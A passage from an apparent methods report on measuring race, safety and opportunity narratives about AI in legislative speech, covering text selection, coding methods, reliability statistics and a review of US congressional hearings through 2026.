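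But the stories differ in nearly every other respect. In a story about biased hiring software, the villain is an employer or a vendor, the victims are particular applicants, and the moral may be to enforce existing civil rights law. In a catastrophe story, the most capable models endanger everyone, and the moral may be to supervise a handful of developers. Merging the two would also hide a change that matters for AI policy, because the total for "safety" could stay the same if legislators talked less about discrimination and more about extinction. Anthis and colleagues cite a study of AI news by Fabrizio Gilardi and others that also lists "immediate societal risks" separately from existential risk.

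So a fourth category is worth having, although "present harms" is a poor name for it. Senator Sanders's warning about lost jobs concerned the next decade, and some catastrophe warnings concern models that companies are already selling. The kind of harm separates the categories better than the date. "Societal harm" could cover discrimination, loss of work or privacy, deception and ordinary crime, and "safety" could cover only mass death, loss of human control and damage on a similar scale. Fraud against a pensioner would then count as societal harm, and an AI-run attack that shuts down a country's hospitals would count as safety. Researchers will need to settle a few borderline cases in the codebook. If they later want a single category for all warnings, they can add the two counts together, whereas splitting a merged category would mean rereading every text.

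## Choosing texts, coding them and checking the codes

Two research teams can apply the same codebook correctly and still disagree about how common the race narrative is if one reads press releases and the other reads hearing transcripts. Before coding starts, researchers must decide which texts to collect, how much text to code as one unit, and which years to cover. They then choose people or programs to do the coding and check how often the coders are wrong.

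### Which texts

Hearing transcripts are an obvious choice because they are public, dated and closely tied to legislation. But the committee's chair sets the topic and picks most of the witnesses, and in the US Congress the minority party usually names only a few.

Counts of narratives in hearing testimony depend on whom the chair invites. If a chair invites four executives who warn about China and one academic who warns about catastrophe, the count will show four race narratives for every safety narrative. If the next chair reverses the proportions, the count will reverse too, even if no one's views have changed. The subject of a hearing also affects the count, because witnesses at a hearing on "Winning the AI Race" will talk about a race even if they object to the idea.

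Researchers can make it less likely that they mistake witnesses' views for legislators' by coding the two groups separately and noting which party invited each witness. The invitations show which narratives a chair wanted the public to hear, but they are poor evidence of what the rest of the legislature believes.

Other texts have their own selection problems.

| Text | Who decides what goes in | Likely effect on a count of stories |
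|---|---|---|
| Floor speeches | Legislators, though party leaders often allocate the time | Party lines and the few members who specialise in AI weigh heavily |
| Bills | Sponsors and legal drafters | Few stories outside the opening statement of findings or purposes |
| Press releases | Press officers | Stories that flatter the sender are common |
| Social media posts | Politicians and their staff | The most active accounts dominate |
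| National strategies | Ministries and drafting committees | One negotiated text stands for a whole government |
| News articles | Journalists, editors and the people they quote | The journalist's story mixes with those of the sources |

When predicting legislation, it is better to take the stories from what sponsors said beforehand than from the bills themselves. If a researcher codes each bill's text for the safety story and then tests whether bills with that story are stricter, the same clauses count as both the supposed cause and part of the result.

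### Which unit, and which years

How common a story appears depends on whether the researcher codes by paragraph or by speech. If a senator gives a 20-paragraph speech and one paragraph contains the race story, the story appears in 5 per cent of paragraphs but 100 per cent of speeches. Both figures are correct, but percentages from a study that codes by paragraph are not comparable with those from a study that codes by speech. Coding by speech also exaggerates the range of stories used by people who give long speeches, because they have more chances to mention each story at least once.

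Small units have the opposite weakness, because they can split up a story. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI-assisted comments on proposed US regulations, takes a middle course by dividing each public comment into claims. A language model then assigns each claim exactly one of 12 frames. This works well for a long comment with several separate arguments, but a claim that a rule will destroy jobs and help China must be coded as either economics or national security. The "safety" frame covers accidents, workers and products, so a warning about human extinction does not clearly fit any frame.

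The paragraph is a sensible unit for coding the three AI stories, as long as the coder can see the whole speech. The researcher should record which speech and speaker each paragraph comes from. Twenty paragraphs from one senator are closer to one observation than to 20, so a statistical test that treats them as independent will overstate the evidence for a pattern.

The choice of years and measure can reverse a trend. In *Mainframes* (2020), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched more than 4,000 articles from Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs*, published from 2012 to 2019. The number of articles that described AI as a competition grew over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. A researcher who counted articles would report that race talk was rising, while one who started in 2015 and used shares would report that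 it was falling.

Pooling texts from several years hides change over time. *A Structured Clustering Approach for Inducing Media Narratives* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its method, which treats news articles as static snapshots. If a senator used the safety narrative in 2023 and the race narrative in 2025, pooled data will suggest mixed views rather than a switch. Dates matter even more when testing whether narratives influenced a vote. Only speeches that legislators gave before the vote can count as a possible cause, because later ones may be excuses for it.

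### Keyword dictionaries

The oldest way to code texts by machine is with a dictionary, a list of terms that the researcher has sorted into categories. A program searches the texts and records a category wherever one of its terms appears. The method is inexpensive and produces the same codes every time, and critics can inspect the list.

Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, used it to extend CSET's first study to 7.9 million articles from 325 US news sources, published between 2012 and 2020. They kept the 125,567 articles that mentioned AI and searched them for four frames:

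- Competition, in which AI development is a race between countries or companies;
- Killer Robots, in which weapons select and attack targets without human supervision;
- World Without Work, in which AI replaces human labour;
- Economic Gold Rush, in which AI raises productivity and creates great wealth.

For the competition frame, the program looked for a mention of AI within 20 characters of a term such as "arms race", "Sputnik", "battle" or "rivalry". Only 3,207 articles, or 2.6 per cent, contained any of the four frames. In 2020 the program found competition 728 times, about as often as the gold rush (337), a world without work (301) and killer robots (96) combined.

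The competition rule also matches phrases that have nothing to do with a race between rivals, such as "AI in the battle against cancer", where only eight characters separate "AI" from "battle". Yet Senator Cruz's promise to "outrace" China contains none of the competition terms that the brief lists. The killer-robots search has a more serious problem for a study of AI safety. Its terms include "existential risk" and "threat to humanity", so a warning that a laboratory might lose control of a chatbot could be placed in a category about weapons.

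Keywords also cannot show why a writer uses a frame. An article that says "there is no AI arms race" counts the same as one that calls for winning it. CSET's first study therefore classified each use of the competition frame by whether its purpose was to motivate a change, explain the state of the world or criticise the frame itself. Explanation was the most common purpose. Motivation and criticism were more common in *Defense One*, which publishes opinion pieces, than in Reuters. The motivating uses are the most important for predicting policy, but they are a minority of what the keywords find.

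In the larger study, Imbrie and colleagues read 250 of the roughly 122,000 unmatched articles and judged that six, or 2.4 per cent, should have matched. At that rate, the program missed around 2,900 articles, nearly as many as it found. Because this estimate rests on only six articles, the real figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1,000 to 6,000.

The brief gives no corresponding figure for false positives. If 1 per cent of the articles without a frame had matched by accident, they would account for about 1,200 of the 3,207 matches. In 2020 the competition frame was more than twice as common as the next frame, so the errors would have to be very uneven across frames to change the ranking, but the exact shares are much less reliable.

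The choice of sources affected the results too. Three press-release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, supplied about 43 per cent of the articles on AI. By the brief's counts, they account for 30 per cent of the competition frames, 45 per cent of the gold-rush frames and under 8 per cent of the killer-robot frames. The database did not include *The Wall Street Journal* or *The Washington Post*. So the study measured corporate publicity, which favours opportunity narratives, along with journalism. Imbrie and colleagues advise caution because adding or removing sources would change the results.

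Building a careful dictionary takes longer than its simplicity suggests. Wolton and colleagues, who coded the articles on hydraulic fracturing, recommend starting with terms from theory, such as "crook" for a villain, and then adding terms from lists of the most frequent words in the texts. The researcher must also set matching rules so that a search for "sent" doesn't find "absent". For terms that carry a judgement, Wolton and colleagues advise showing them to coders in random order, without their categories, and allowing "none" as an answer, and they look for agreement above 95 per cent.

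Character roles remain the hardest part to code. The same oil association may be a villain in one article and a hero in the next, so Wolton and colleagues had to look at the words around each name. Coding OpenAI's role would pose the same difficulty. In research on AI narratives, dictionaries are most useful for the first step, finding the passages about AI that a better coder should read.

### Trained classifiers

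A trained classifier learns from examples that people have already labelled. It can recognise wordings that nobody thought to list, and once trained it takes little computing power to run. Other researchers can also rerun the same program years later, whereas the maker of a commercial language model may have withdrawn it by then.

Most of the work in building a classifier is labelling the examples. *Entity Framing and Role Portrayal in the News* (Mahmoud, Xie and colleagues, 2025) assigns roles to more than 5,800 mentions of people, organisations and other entities in 1,378 articles in five languages. It uses 22 roles, grouped under protagonist, antagonist and innocent. All the articles concern climate change or the war between Russia and Ukraine. A classifier trained on them would learn who tends to be blamed in those disputes, so a researcher studying AI would need new labels. Labels also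 go out of date, as Schiff's ethics frame did, so a classifier trained on old hearings needs examples from recent ones.

### Language models

The researcher gives a large language model the codebook as written instructions, and the model returns the labels. The model needs no training examples for the task, but the researcher still needs human labels to test it.

Stammbach, Antoniak and Ash (2022), in *Heroes, Villains, and Victims, and GPT-3*, showed early on that a language model could label the roles in a narrative. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to name the hero, villain and victim in local newspaper articles about fracking. It matched 63 per cent of 57 human labels, while a dictionary method matched 33 per cent. But GPT-3 named someone for every role even when the text had no such character, and the score excluded those cases. In single paragraphs of presidential speeches, it often assigned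 all three roles to one person because the paragraph mentioned nobody else. Its list of villains included a "teacher who comes in early". Stammbach and colleagues suggested the simplest remedy, which is to let the model answer "not applicable", and any study of AI speeches should do so.

*Narrative Media Framing in Political Discourse* reports a harder and more detailed test, in which researchers and six models from 2024 labelled the same 100 US news articles on climate change. The researchers scored the models with F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's labels that are right) and recall (the share of the true cases that it finds). F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either is low. Here it is averaged across the possible answers, so rare answers count as much as common ones.

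The table compares the best model on each task with a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer. The last column shows agreement among the human coders, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. F1 and alpha are different scales, so the columns are only roughly comparable.

| Task | Possible answers | Baseline F1 | Best model's F1 | Human agreement (alpha) |
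|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of hero | 10 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Type of villain | 10 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Type of victim | 10 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Which role is in focus | 3 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Conflict or resolution | 4 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Cultural story | 3 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Whole narrative | 16 | 0.02 | 0.34 | Not reported as alpha |

The weaker models relied on stereotypes, labelling environmental activists as heroes and pollution as the villain, though they had those roles in few of the articles. A model coding AI hearings could make the same mistake by labelling China as the villain when a speaker mentions China but blames American laboratories.

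Cutting the choice from 16 narratives to three similar ones raised GPT-4o's score only from 0.26 to 0.27. Breaking the task into parts helped more. People agreed 37 per cent of the time when they picked a whole narrative from a list of descriptions. When they first labelled the characters, focus, conflict and cultural story and derived the narrative from those, they agreed 63 per cent of the time and worked faster.

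Models also improved when they received the characters and the focus along with the article. Most of the remaining errors confused narratives that had the same characters. For example, the government was to blame in two narratives, but one was for more government control and the other was against it. Race and opportunity narratives about AI can also share a hero, so the instructions need a separate question about the plot.

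These scores come from two-year-old models tested on one subject, and current models may do far better. Still, the scores are a reason not to assume that a model can code stories just because it can summarise them.

Other studies report higher scores on different tasks. *Large language models as a substitute for human experts* (2025) found GPT-4 correct up to 95 per cent of the time on tweets and news articles from four countries, but the codes were simple, such as whether a text was political. Performance fell on the longer articles, and hearing transcripts are longer still. *Applying Large Language Models to Characterize Public Narratives* (2025), which studies the stories leaders tell to mobilise people, reports an average F1 of 0.80 over 14 codes, but on only eight narratives. *LLMs for public narrative understanding* (2025), from the same project, adds that the models were near human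 level on explicit, personal elements and weaker on collective and forward-looking ones, which matters here because the race, safety and opportunity narratives are all about what will happen to a whole society.

Models also tend to apply codes too often. *Applying the Character-Role Narrative Framework with LLMs to Investigate Environmental Narratives* (Grasso, Locci and Stede, 2025) compares how two people and several models marked each hero, villain, victim and beneficiary in 300 tweets and 150 paragraphs from scientific editorials. In the tweets, the two people marked 82 and 87 victims, while GPT-4 marked 179. GPT-4 was still the best of the models, with an F1 of 0.65 on the tweets and 0.70 on the editorials, measured against the human coder it matched more closely. The two people scored 0.76 and 0.84 against each other.

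The effect on a study depends on which measure it uses. With all the tweets pooled, the devil-angel index is +0.13 using GPT-4's labels, and +0.25 and +0.13 using the two people's labels. The extra victims show up only in the solidarity shift, which is −0.46 with GPT-4's labels and about −0.6 with either person's. A researcher who relied on GPT-4 would overestimate how much the tweets focused on victims.

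*LLM-based Detection of Manipulative Political Narratives* (2026) describes the same tendency in a model classifying social media posts. The model found 91.7 per cent of the posts that a human rater considered manipulative, but it also flagged posts that the rater considered ordinary opinion. It tended to flag a post whenever it could find a plausible justification. When a narrative is rare, these false positives can distort its count more than a few missed cases would.

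A model's written analysis needs checking, just as its labels do. Stephens, Llewellyn and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Facilitate Qualitative Political Narrative Analysis?*, compared four models' analyses of the European Union's State of the Union speeches with those of expert scholars. By automatic measures of similarity, the models' analyses were about as close to the scholars' as the scholars' were to one another. But closer reading showed that the models had made factual errors and neglected the less prominent narratives.

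### Checking the codes against people

Every method needs a sample that people have coded. The researcher draws passages at random from the full collection, and at least two people code them without consulting each other. If the coders agree well enough, they settle their remaining disagreements, and the researcher compares the program's labels with the agreed codes.

To judge whether coders agree well enough, we need a measure that allows for chance agreement. Suppose two people look for the safety story in 100 passages. Both find it in two passages, each finds it in four more that the other rejects, and both reject the remaining 90. They agree on 92 per cent of the passages, but on only two of the ten in which at least one of them saw the story.

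Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, recommend Krippendorff's alpha for this reason. It compares the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement that chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

In the example, the coders disagreed on 8 passages of 100, so observed disagreement is 0.08. Together they used the safety label 12 times and the other label 188 times. Two labels drawn at random from those 200 would differ with probability (2 × 12 × 188) / (200 × 199), or about 0.113. Alpha is 1 − 0.08/0.113, or about 0.29.

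By the usual thresholds, an alpha of 0.8 is good and 0.667 is the lowest acceptable value, so these data are not usable. *Assessing Questionable and Responsible Research Practices in Psychology Master’s Theses* applies these thresholds and shows that raw percentage agreement is a poor guide to reliability. Its coders agreed in 83 per cent of theses on whether the student had reported an effect size, and alpha was 0.66. They agreed only 45.8 per cent of the time on how many results a thesis contained, but alpha was 0.68. This can happen because counts can take many values and alpha can treat small disagreements as less serious than large ones.

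An alpha from a small sample is only an estimate. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five people rated 40 newspaper articles and reached an alpha of 0.76, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.81. The probability that the true value was below the higher standard of 0.8 was about 95 per cent. If a study reports 0.76 without an interval, readers can't judge how likely it is that the true value misses that standard.

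Researchers can also inflate agreement unintentionally. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, warns against choosing coders who are close acquaintances or have a stake in the result, and against letting them discuss how to read the instructions. These practices raise alpha without making the codebook any clearer to a stranger. The two coders in the study of environmental tweets were on the same research team, one was an author of the paper, and they discussed their early disagreements. This is normal practice, but the human scores in that study may be somewhat too high as a result.

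Rare stories need large samples. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a guide for users of a text-analysis program, suggests coding enough passages that chance alone would produce at least five agreements on each code. If a story appears in 20 per cent of passages, two coders who each marked that share at random would both mark about 4 per cent of passages, so they need 125. If it appears in 5 per cent, they would both mark about 0.25 per cent, so they need 2,000. Researchers can use a smaller sample if they include a higher share of passages that look relevant, provided they weight the results to match the full collection.

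Having two language models check each other does not replace human coders, because both models can make the same mistake. Suppose that, out of 1,000 passages, 50 tell the safety story and another 100 say that a Chinese victory would be "catastrophic". If both models label exactly those 150 as safety, alpha between them is 1 even though two thirds of their safety labels are wrong. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* points out that alpha does not distinguish systematic bias from random error. Running one model several times is an even weaker check, because it shows only whether the model's labels are consistent.

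Disagreement between runs can show which passages need human review. In the GPT-4 study of tweets and news articles, a human expert reviewed the passages on which repeated runs differed, and accuracy improved. This method misses passages that the model gives the same wrong code in every run.

A single accuracy figure can also mislead. If 3 per cent of passages contain the safety story, a program that never finds it is 97 per cent accurate. Gielens, Sowula and Leifeld assessed precision and recall as well as accuracy in *Goodbye Human Annotators?*, which compared ChatGPT with human coders on debates about basic income and pensions. A study of AI stories should report precision and recall for each story, since a good average can hide a bad result for the rarest one.

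### Correcting a share for coding errors

Once researchers know how often a program errs, they can correct its totals. They need two rates from the human-coded sample. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of passages with the story that the program flags. Specificity is the share of passages without the story that the program does not flag.

The share that the program reports is a mixture of correct hits and false alarms:

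observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a program flags 15 per cent of speeches as containing the safety story, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The true share is (0.15 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.7, or about 7 per cent. In 1,000 speeches, about 71 contain the story, and the program finds 57 of them. It also flags 93 of the 929 speeches that do not, so more than half of the 150 speeches it flags are false alarms.

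The same error rates distort the figure for a common story much less. If 40 per cent of the speeches tell the race story, the program will report 38 per cent. The race story is then almost six times as common as the safety story, but the program makes it look only two and a half times as common. A fairly accurate program can therefore make catastrophe warnings seem like a major theme of a debate in which few people raised them.

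The correction is only as accurate as the two rates. If the researchers estimated a specificity of 0.9 from 200 speeches without the story, the true value could still be 0.86 or 0.94, and the corrected share would be 1.5 per cent or 12 per cent. If specificity were below 0.85, the formula would give a negative share, meaning that the estimated error rates do not fit the data.

Error rates may also differ between groups. Suppose 7 per cent of speeches in each of two parties contain the safety story, but one party often calls a Chinese victory "catastrophic", which the program miscodes as the safety story. If specificity is 0.85 for that party and 0.95 for the other, the program will report about 20 per cent and 10 per cent, and a researcher would see a party difference that does not exist. Researchers therefore have to estimate error rates separately for each party and, when measuring a trend,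 for each period.

Correcting the total does not identify which speeches the program mislabelled. In a study that links each legislator's stories to votes, those wrong labels stay in the data and usually make any link look weaker than it is. For a rare story, the best remedy is often to have people read every passage the program flagged. In the example, they would read 150 speeches instead of 1,000. This would remove the false alarms, so the only remaining errors would be the 14 or so speeches that the program missed.

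### A checklist for judging a published study

1. Who chose the speakers or sources? If a committee chair, a press office or a database did, check whether the conclusion is about them or about a wider group.
2. What is the unit, and do the percentages refer to sentences, speeches or documents?
3. Does the trend survive a different starting year, and does it hold for both counts and shares?
4. If the study links stories to decisions, did the speakers tell the stories before the decisions?
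5. Could a passage that rejects or quotes a story count as telling it?
6. Could the coder, human or machine, answer "none"?
7. Did at least two people code a random sample independently, and was anyone among them without a stake in the result?
8. Is there an alpha for each story, with an interval, or only a percentage of agreement or an average across codes?
9. Did the researchers test the program against people on the same kind of text, language and period, and name the exact model and instructions?
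10. Are precision and recall available for the rarest story?
11. Would the main finding hold if the error rates were slightly worse, or if they differed between the parties, countries or years in the comparison?
12. Can outsiders see the codebook, the labels and enough of the texts to recode a few dozen passages themselves?

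## What hearings and parliamentary speeches show

Researchers have begun to code what legislators say about AI, though few use categories that match the race, safety and opportunity narratives. The two main studies are a close reading of six US Senate hearings and a machine-coded collection of speeches from 33 parliaments. For the US Congress since 2025, we depend mostly on transcripts, journalism and one rough count posted on an internet forum.

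### Six Senate hearings on AI oversight

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) is an analysis of the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate. Twenty-one witnesses appeared, and the recordings total 15 hours. The first three hearings covered rules for AI in general, and the others covered journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation, then grouped statements of about three lines each into themes to look for assumptions about AI that participants shared.

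Leach puts the technology industry's share of the witnesses at ten out of sixteen, but the article's appendix lists 21 people, eight of them under the technology industry alone. Including three who are also listed under academia or ethics research makes 11, and including two listed as formerly in the industry makes 13. The industry's share is therefore 38, 52 or 62 per cent, depending on who is counted. It was the largest group in every case, but the two higher figures include Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who had called for a pause in training the most powerful systems.

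Leach found three shared assumptions: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American AI serves American values and interests, which Leach calls "AI nationalism". Leach says industry representatives supplied these ideas and senators repeated them with fewer qualifications. For example, Sam Altman told the first hearing that OpenAI's tools might one day help cure cancer, but that current systems "aren't yet capable of doing these things". At the second hearing, Senator Blumenthal, the chair, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

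The order of the statements does not always fit this account. Leach cites Senator Richard Durbin's praise for AI's "enormous" potential, but the official transcript of the first hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows that Durbin spoke before any witness did, and that Blumenthal had already mentioned the promise of curing cancer. Leach also quotes NVIDIA's William Dally saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle and Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. The senators may well have picked up these ideas from companies beforehand, but they cannot have got them from witnesses who had not yet testified.

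Speakers brought up China for different reasons. Dally wanted senators to weigh national security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead". Rijul Gupta, chief executive of Deep Media, warned against copying China's state-driven approach to regulation. Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the Communist Party's values, and wanted American AI to strengthen open markets and democracy. Of the three, only Dally presented a lead over a rival as being at stake, so only that remark comes close to a race story under the coding table. Leach's category of AI nationalism also includes Altman's request that new laws spare small companies and open-source projects, although that request doesn't involve a rival.

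None of Leach's themes covers catastrophe, but warnings of it were not necessarily rare. The witnesses at the second hearing were Bengio, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had signed the same call for a pause. Leach was looking for assumptions that served the industry, and mentions warnings mainly as a contrast. For instance, Blumenthal thought that superhuman AI might be a couple of years away, yet said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen". Leach treats this as a belief in technological inevitability, but it could also have been an ordinary political forecast.

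Leach coded the hearings alone and reports no check by a second coder. The quotations show that speakers held each assumption and how they argued from it. Leach writes "frequently" without giving counts, so the quotations don't show how common each assumption was. All five senators Leach quotes are Democrats, so readers can't use the article to compare the parties. It does show that at least one Democrat was raising China's AI as a threat in May 2023, at a hearing that a Democrat chaired.

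### May 2023 and May 2025

The R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) uses two Senate hearings to argue that the mood in Congress changed. R Street is a think tank that favours light regulation, and the article's author had recently testified at three congressional hearings on AI. In this account, the 2023 debate was "far more fear-based", with calls for licensing and new regulators, but by 2025 the race with China had become the dominant concern.

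The table compares the two hearings, using the senators' opening statements for the last three rows.

| | May 16, 2023 | May 8, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | Judiciary subcommittee, Democratic chair | Commerce, Republican chair |
| Title | "Rules for Artificial Intelligence" | "Winning the AI Race" |
| Witnesses | Executives of OpenAI and IBM, and an academic critic of current AI | Executives of OpenAI, AMD, CoreWeave and Microsoft |
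| Main dangers | Disinformation, discrimination, fraud, lost jobs | Losing to China; for Cruz, also over-regulation |
| Mentions of China | One, in passing, by a Republican | Central for both parties |
| Remedies | Testing, disclosure, liability, bans on some uses | Cruz: fewer rules. Cantwell: research money, chip-making, technical standards |

R Street is right that many participants in 2023 wanted regulation. Pillsbury, a law firm, names four senators who supported the idea of a federal AI agency at that hearing, including the Republican Lindsey Graham. Akin Gump (2023), another law firm, writes in a memorandum that witnesses advocated licensing. IBM's Christina Montgomery was more cautious and asked for rules on specific uses of AI, "not regulating the technology itself" (quoted in Leach).

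"Fear-based" is a looser description. The fears Blumenthal listed when he opened the hearing were mostly of societal harm, and the "biggest nightmare" was the loss of millions of jobs. Senator Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb, and said he did not know. Blumenthal also said that "sensible safeguards are not in opposition to innovation". Senator Kennedy's warning about a "berserk wing" came at the same hearing, but a coder would find very little of the safety story in the opening statements.

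The executives who testified in 2025 were also more open to a government role than R Street's account suggests. Cantwell asked them whether the industry needed standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency with few regulatory powers. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), three of the four said yes. Altman replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." Cruz had complained in his opening statement that many in the industry "foolishly have supported such paternalism".

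Altman is the most useful witness for measuring change because he testified at both hearings. In 2023, according to a *New York Times* report that R Street quotes, he "implored lawmakers to regulate artificial intelligence". In 2025 he called proposals for government approval before release "disastrous". R Street attributes the shift partly to the new administration's friendlier policy. Altman may have changed his mind, or he may have seen less need to offer concessions once a president who opposed strict rules took office, and we can't determine which from transcripts.

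Altman attended both hearings, but almost everyone else was different. Amy Klobuchar is the only senator whom both transcripts list as present. The subject also differed, since Cruz had announced that the 2025 hearing would examine how "removing regulatory barriers" could speed innovation. A comparison of the two hearings therefore cannot separate a change in senators' views from a change in who was speaking.

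Cruz's record is a reason to suspect that the second explanation is right. Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* quotes him warning in 2016 about "ceding leadership in developing artificial intelligence to China, Russia and other foreign governments". By 2025 his account of the AI race had changed little, but he had gone from chairing a subcommittee to chairing the full committee, which gave him more power to set the agenda.

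### The race story in both parties

By 2026 the race narrative was common in both parties. Roll Call reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in January that the country "is in an AI arms race with China", as his committee considered a bill to let the president waive some environmental requirements for mineral refineries. Andy Barr, another Republican, cited the race to argue for more coal power. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, saw "an overwhelming consensus that America must lead the AI race" and concluded that Congress should restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China.

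These morals only partly follow party lines. The Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican chair, Brian Mast, also used the "AI arms race" to argue for chip controls, specifically a requirement that certain chips be able to verify their location. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition is real but that people use the narrative to "unlock" policies that should be judged on their own merits.

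Blake Moore, a Republican on the Ways and Means Committee, complained in January that talk of winning the race had become commonplace and asked what strategies lay behind it. If almost every member tells the race story, researchers can learn little about how a member will vote from whether that member tells it. The story's moral, or how much the member emphasizes the race compared with other concerns, will usually be more informative.

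### Superintelligence and loss of control

Seven weeks after Cruz's 2025 hearing, the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing that combined the race and safety stories. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight "a rogue AI army". He called the army a form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities, and then warned that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI" (U.S. Congress, 2025).

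One witness, former Pentagon official Beall (2025), combined the stories more systematically, telling the committee that the United States was in two AI races with China. The first was a familiar contest for economic, military and geopolitical advantage, and the second was a race towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, which Beall called unprecedented and harder to understand.

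Republicans also took up the warnings. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that Dusty Johnson suspected the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many committee members, and that Nathaniel Moran asked about the risks of AI systems automating AI research. Transformer, a newsletter sympathetic to such concerns, thought this level of awareness would have been unthinkable a few months earlier, but conceded that Washington had seen a similar moment in spring 2023.

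This hearing only partly fits R Street's account of a Congress that moved from fear to competition. Krishnamoorthi feared both China and AI itself, and proposed that nobody should release an American or Chinese system "until we know it's safe". Under the "every story" rule, a coder would count such a speech as both race and safety, so race talk can increase without safety talk decreasing.

The January 2026 post *what washington says about agi* gives a rough measure of the views of members of Congress. It appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI risk. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched for public statements by every member, and OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored each member from 0 to 100 on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about a risk to all humanity, and how far competition with China drove their views.

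Claude found no substantial quotations about AI for 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. About 20 members appeared to take AGI seriously. The post names ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Senator Sanders, an independent. It describes ten of the 11 non-Republicans as at least somewhat concerned about safety, but only four of the Republicans. Most of the other six Republicans worried about losing to China. Nancy Mace, for example, said that if the United States fell behind in the race, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison".

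The writer calls the scores noisy, and some of the evidence behind them is thin. The post classes Senator Hawley as concerned about safety and supports this with his statement that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist", which does not mention a catastrophe. In the quotation used for Representative Eric Burlison, he says only that AI may be among the century's most consequential technologies. The writer checked the post's quotations and some of the scores, but did not compare the scores with a random sample coded by people. Another weakness is that the China scale can give the same score to a member who wants fewer rules and one who wants export controls.

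The post also mixes statements from different years, so it cannot show a trend. Schiff's counts of congressional messages stop in 2019. Nobody appears to have published yearly counts of how often members of Congress mentioned superintelligence or loss of control from 2023 to 2026, so the case that such talk has grown relies on reporting.

Reporting on what lawmakers say about AI is extensive for 2026. At a House roundtable in April, Republican Eli Crane asked whether, in pursuing the AI race, "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to an account on Rep. Min's office website. On September 3, Senator Sanders announced legislation for a permanent ban on superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to propose one.

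A week later, insiders at Anthropic warned that AI could end humanity. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes a House Democrat who wanted Congress to "act with urgency". *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes proposals from both parties as concern grew that developers could lose control of their most capable models. But *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (eNCA, 2026) found little agreement on whether or how to intervene, and *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (WPLG, 2026) reported that President Trump was largely dismissing the concerns.

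By September 2026, some speakers were using race language to argue for restraint. Representative Ro Khanna wrote to three Chinese AI companies that month that "neither the US nor China wins if humans lose control of this technology". IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026) links the letters to a September 23 hearing on a binding and verifiable agreement between the two countries. On September 30, Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, told Hawley's subcommittee that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing each other towards superintelligence" (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, 2026). He put the chance that AI companies would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50 per cent.

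A keyword search for "race" would group Kokotajlo's testimony with Cruz's speeches, even though Cruz warns that America will lose the race and Kokotajlo warns that the competition itself is dangerous. Under the coding table, Kokotajlo's testimony is a safety narrative with American companies as the villains. A researcher who missed this distinction might record a rise in the race narrative during a month when many speakers were arguing against racing.

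Members of Congress probably did talk more about losing control of AI in 2026, since the subject came up in both parties and in several settings. But journalists seek out alarmed members and seldom report on those who say nothing. Without a count of all members' speeches, we can't tell whether concern spread through Congress or a small group spoke more often.

### Speeches from 33 parliaments

Chueri and Törnberg provide the kind of systematic count that Congress lacks, but only for speeches about AI and work. Their collection covers January 2023 to April 2026, so it ends before the alarm of September 2026. Most of the speeches come from full sittings of lower houses, so the US data leave out committee hearings and the Senate.

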